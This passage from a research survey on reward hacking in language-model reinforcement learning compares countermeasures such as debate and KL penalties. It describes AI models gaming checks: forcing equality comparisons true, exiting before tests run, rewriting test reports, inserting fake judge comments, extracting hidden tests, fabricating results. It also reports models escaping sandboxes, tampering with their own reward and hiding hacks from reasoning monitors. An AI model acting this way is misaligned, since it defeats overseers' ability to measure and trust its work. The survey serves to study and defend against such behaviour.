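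Some methods update the reward model without collecting new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann and Ishida, 2025) repeatedly reweights the old comparisons so that those most like the current policy's answers count more. This led to better policies on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't help with a new hack if nothing like it appears in the old data.

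*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's own answers. The reward model scores them, discards ambiguous cases and treats the rest as positive or negative examples. No outside source checks these labels, so a hack that the reward model overrates could become a positive example and make the error worse.

### Debate

When neither labels nor tests are available, another model can look for mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same policy acted as both a solver that answers the problem and a critic that argues against the solution. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was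 correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or the opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The solver reached 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between them.

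The gain's persistence matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training. Part of that persistence may come from slower training, since debate used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver's first answer. The results combine three runs without a critic and four runs with a critic, while training on the true answers was run only once.

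Debate also made a new kind of hacking possible. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic won almost every debate with long arguments that swayed the judge, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, at the risk of cutting off explanations of subtle errors. Even with limits, the critic sometimes resorted to bold type and capital letters. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a misleading critique is acceptable if it leads to better solutions, since only the solver's first answer is kept in deployment.

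The impossibility result applies to debate, because the judge receives no labels and would give the same verdicts whichever answers were correct. Debate relies on real errors being easier to demonstrate to the judge than invented ones, which was only partly true in the experiments. When Kenton and colleagues used true labels to train a critic to persuade the judge of the right verdict, the critic improved slowly, although a model trained to give the verdict itself learned to judge well.

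It is unclear how capable the judge must be. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Debate still helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. But in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate without training the debaters and found that it helped only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

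Mathematics is also a favourable setting, because a critic can often point to a specific wrong step. On questions of judgment, a persuasive but false criticism may be much harder to expose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that even in theory the method works only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, so a solver and a critic that cooperated could fool the judge.

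## Do the results carry over to large training runs?

Researchers tested most of the methods compared so far on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, usually for a few hundred steps and against one loophole they had planted or already knew about. Developers of frontier models train far larger models on many environments at once, and often discover a loophole only when the model starts using it. They have disclosed a fair amount about hacking in such runs, but very little that could be used to compare countermeasures. A rare exception is the debate experiment in which Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model.

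### What Anthropic found in its own runs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the most detailed disclosure. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits.

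Unlike exploiting a gap in one test suite, writing notes to a reviewer might earn reward on any task that a model judge scores. Many tasks could therefore reinforce this hack at once, as with the widely accepted wrong answers in Li and colleagues' toy model.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its production mix for faults ranging from hackable rewards to broken tasks. It returned the flagged environments to training only after repairs. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

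Anthropic's remedies were therefore monitoring, repair and a return to an earlier checkpoint. It also reports evidence that adding environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce hacking. The post gives no hack rate for any production run and doesn't mention a KL penalty, gradient regularisation or reward shaping. Anthropic may use these methods and find them insufficient, or it may not use them.

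### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

Small experiments mostly measure whether a model hacks the task it trains on. In large runs, developers also worry about what else the model learns. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about three ways to cheat on coding tasks: making every equality comparison come out true, ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and rewriting the test report so that failures count as passes. They did this either by describing the cheats in the prompt or by training the model on synthetic documents about them. They then applied reinforcement learning in production coding environments where the cheats worked.

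Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Training on the documents alone didn't have this effect, which suggests that the hacking itself was the cause. Inoculation prompting reduced this misbehavior, but according to *Steering RL Training*, the study didn't examine how it affected performance.

Anthropic later ran a larger test, training an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that the company knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

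This is good evidence that extensive hacking in training can have serious effects at scale. It is weaker evidence about ordinary runs, because every environment in the experiment was hackable. The reported comparison also lacks a model trained for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments, so it does not separate the effect of hacking from that of further reinforcement learning. The experiment does not explain the real incidents that prompted it, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later investigated the most worrying model's biased reasoning in those incidents and found no single root cause in training.

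Outsiders can't repeat these experiments exactly, because Anthropic's models and environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore rebuilt the earlier study with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but both GPT-OSS models did not.

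The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one test but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials in three others. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise three hacks, whereas more varied hacks might teach it to look for exploits in general. If so, experiments with a single planted loophole understate how far hacking spreads in a run with hundreds of different flaws.

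### A KL penalty on larger models

The same experiments tested a KL penalty on models larger than most of those in earlier sections. When the prompt described the hacks, most runs learned to hack, whether they had no penalty or a coefficient of 0.005 or 0.02. Weakening the penalty only made a 32-billion-parameter model learn to hack sooner. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues saw no hacking from Qwen3-4B with a coefficient of 0.05. Their model had to discover the loophole by chance, while these models could read about it in the prompt, so the penalty may mainly prevent discovery. However, the coefficients and training algorithms also differed.

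Unexpectedly, models trained with the penalty at 0.02 more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. This may be because reasoning openly about a hack departs from the starting model over many tokens, whereas the hack itself may take only a few. A penalty with this effect would make hacks harder to catch with monitors that read the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues don't claim to have established the effect, since they compared only two pairs of runs and did not repeat them with other random seeds.

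### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a spuriously high score that affected a deployed model. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. An optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By these figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

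The company compared answers to the same training problems with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with these words higher. Mentions of goblins were a cue for playfulness, much as length can be a cue for quality in a reward model. A single mention did no harm, so no drop in evaluation results alerted the developers.

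Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the words further. Reinforcement learning makes them more common in the model's answers, those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and fine-tuning makes the words more common again. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many of these words.

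A penalty on divergence under the default prompt, such as the one Zhao and colleagues proposed, targets the direct spread from one persona to another. It doesn't help once the words are in the fine-tuning data, because the reference model then has the habit too, and a KL penalty towards that model would help to preserve the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to the model's prompt in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI didn't report how large the reward's bias was or whether the run used regularisation. Its account shows that a bias in one of many rewards can survive into later models, which an experiment with a single training run couldn't reveal.

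### Growing sensitivity to the grader

Long training may also change how a model finds hacks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents saying that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. If the first copy uses it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

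They applied this to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. In two tests of honesty, the late checkpoint's behaviour also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to hack. For one coding style, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The grader gap doesn't measure how often a model hacks, since a model can try to satisfy its grader and still behave well. But a policy that reasons about what its grader rewards might work out an exploit instead of finding it by chance. That would weaken any method that relies on hacks being rare at the start of training. Højmark and colleagues also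 cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of internal activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

### Hack rates in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which report tests of a model at release. Anthropic's cards include coding problems with no honest solution, so any apparent success is a hack. The table gives hack rates in percent from *Reward Hacking* (an online summary of the Mythos Preview card) and the technology site All Things How.

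| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that discourages hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0 | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |

All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts for each. If so, Mythos Preview's lead over the other models under the ordinary prompt is only three attempts, or 7.5 points, with a standard error of about 11 points. The drop from 37.5% for Opus 4.6 to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 under the other prompt is more likely to be real.

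Tests with impossible problems measure how readily a model hacks when hacking is most tempting, so their rates can't be compared with those on ordinary, solvable problems. But if a developer starts a new run from a model that hacks in these tests, or from data that it wrote, a KL penalty would help preserve the hacking, as it would the goblins.

R&D World quotes OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", but the quoted passage gives no rate. None of the published rates comes with a comparison between two versions of a model that differ only in their regularisation, so a fall from one release to the next could come from better environments, different training data or a method like those in earlier sections.

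Another way to estimate how often models hack is to close loopholes in a benchmark and measure how much scores fall. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, ran models on software benchmarks with its standard set-up and with a stricter one that limits access to known fixes. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.16% under the standard set-up and 82.03% under the strict one. Cursor concludes that hacking is far more common in newer models, although GPT models generally had smaller gaps. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on one of the benchmarks. The gap probably understates how often a model copies a fix, because a model that copies a fix it could have written itself passes under both set-ups.

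### When cheating makes ability impossible to measure

Hacking also makes it harder to measure how much useful learning a method preserves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment. In one case, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how one scores these attempts.

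| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of at least 24. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may understate ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

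For a frontier model on long tasks, the measured hack rate and accuracy both depend on how well the evaluators detect cheating. Small experiments can avoid this problem with an exact checker. METR says that if future models misbehave much less often, that could be more concerning, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Likewise, a method that appears to reduce hacking in frontier models may have taught them to hide it.

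### Trouble with replication

Even among small models, one team's model may rarely exploit a loophole that another team's model exploits readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers trained mainly Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on these problems, using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

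EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without the request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. The two models were about equally able to hack, but Qwen was less inclined to, which EleutherAI suspects is why the Qwen models learned slowly.

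That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B learned to hack within about 100 steps in the LeetCode environment, where one exploit works on every problem. With 26 exploits spread evenly over the problems, each would work on only about 4% of them, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that training tends to suppress hacks that work on so few prompts. However, EleutherAI tried changing the mix of exploits and still didn't get fast hacking. GPT-OSS doesn't always hack quickly either, as the models that failed to learn from synthetic documents show. Golechha and colleagues had to use harder problems and settings that encourage exploration to get consistent hacking from their other models.

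Reports about the LeetCode environment itself also conflict. One user ran the published code without any intervention and saw almost no hacking, and the reason is unclear. Another user writes on Manifund, a funding site, that the environment replicates. A similar report elsewhere, possibly by the same person, describes a run that mixed in answers from a model that already hacked, so it doesn't test whether a model finds the loophole on its own. Published studies are better evidence that the environment replicates, because Qwen3-4B also learned to hack in it in experiments by Wu and Tang and by Zhao and colleagues.

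A hack rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a method works unless an unprotected model hacks under the same conditions. Repeating the runs is just as important. In Wong and colleagues' experiments on easier problems, 40% of runs without a detector never learned to hack, so a useless method tested there would have a 6% chance of producing three clean runs out of three. In general, if all three runs are clean, the method's failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With ten clean runs out of ten, that upper limit falls to 26%.

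Such repetition is affordable only for small models. The original LeetCode benchmark cost $7,909 in computing, most of it for renting GPUs. A developer can't train a frontier model ten times to compare penalties, but it could branch several short runs from a checkpoint saved shortly before hacking began and test a different countermeasure in each. Anthropic had such a checkpoint when it rolled back Mythos Preview, but its account describes only the run that continued on the changed environments.
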